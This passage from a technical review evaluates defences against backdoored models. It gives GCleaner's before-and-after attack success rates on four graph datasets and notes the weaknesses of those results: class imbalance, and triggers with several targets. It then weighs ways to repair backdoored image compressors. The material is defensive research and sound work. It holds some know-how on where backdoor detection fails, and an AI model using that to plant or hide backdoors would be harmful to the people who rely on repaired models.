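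The next table averages the results over four attacks, including the fixed subgraph and Xi and colleagues' generator.

| Data set | Attack success, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 85.2% | 1.1% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| COLLAB | 80.4% | 3.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| AIDS | 96.9% | 4.9% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| Fingerprint | 97.8% | 5.5% | 60.9% | 59.8% |

After GCleaner repaired the models using 3% of the clean data, no attack succeeded more than 7% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

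The Bitcoin row is less impressive than it looks, because about 72% of the graphs in that data set belong to the non-target class. A model that gave every graph that label would have an attack success rate of zero and be slightly more accurate than either model in the table. AIDS is a better test, because four-fifths of its graphs belong to the target class, so a model that favoured the larger class would appear easy to attack.

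Neural Cleanse compares labels to find one that stands out, so a backdoor for every label interferes with it. GCleaner doesn't make this comparison and wouldn't have that problem, but it might still miss most of the triggers. Its generator looks for one effect that makes all the outputs alike, whereas three triggers with separate targets would produce three different outputs. It would probably find one trigger, and the defender would have to repeat the process without knowing when to stop. All four attacks in these tests had a single target, so the tests don't show how well GCleaner handles triggers with separate targets.

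More recent graph defences, such as PRAETORIAN, combine unlearning with a search of the training data, so they need the poisoned training graph. GCleaner was designed for people who have downloaded only the finished model.

### Repairing an image compressor

The defences tested on backdoored compressors mainly alter the images before compression, and it isn't obvious how to apply the repair methods above. A compressor has no class labels to search through, so a defender who tried trigger inversion would have to guess what the trigger does. The defender could search for a faint pattern that greatly increases file size, and for another that ruins the picture. But to find a trigger that makes a segmentation model label cars as road, the defender would also need a suitable vision model to test and a guess at which labels the attacker wanted to change.

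A low score would also be hard to interpret. Universal adversarial patterns can mislead a model that has no backdoor, and they may do the same to a clean compressor. The defender would need a clean compressor of the same design to know how large an effect to expect without a backdoor.

A defender can fine-tune the encoder on clean images, since the ordinary compression loss needs no labels. But the results for classifiers aren't encouraging, and clean images would again provide little training signal to change the model's response to the trigger.

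The attacks on compressors change only the encoder, so a defender could discard it and train a new one to work with the existing entropy model and decoder. This would take much more computation than fine-tuning, but it should remove all the encoder's backdoors, and previously saved files would still open. If the original developer's encoder is available from a trusted source, reinstalling it would be simpler.
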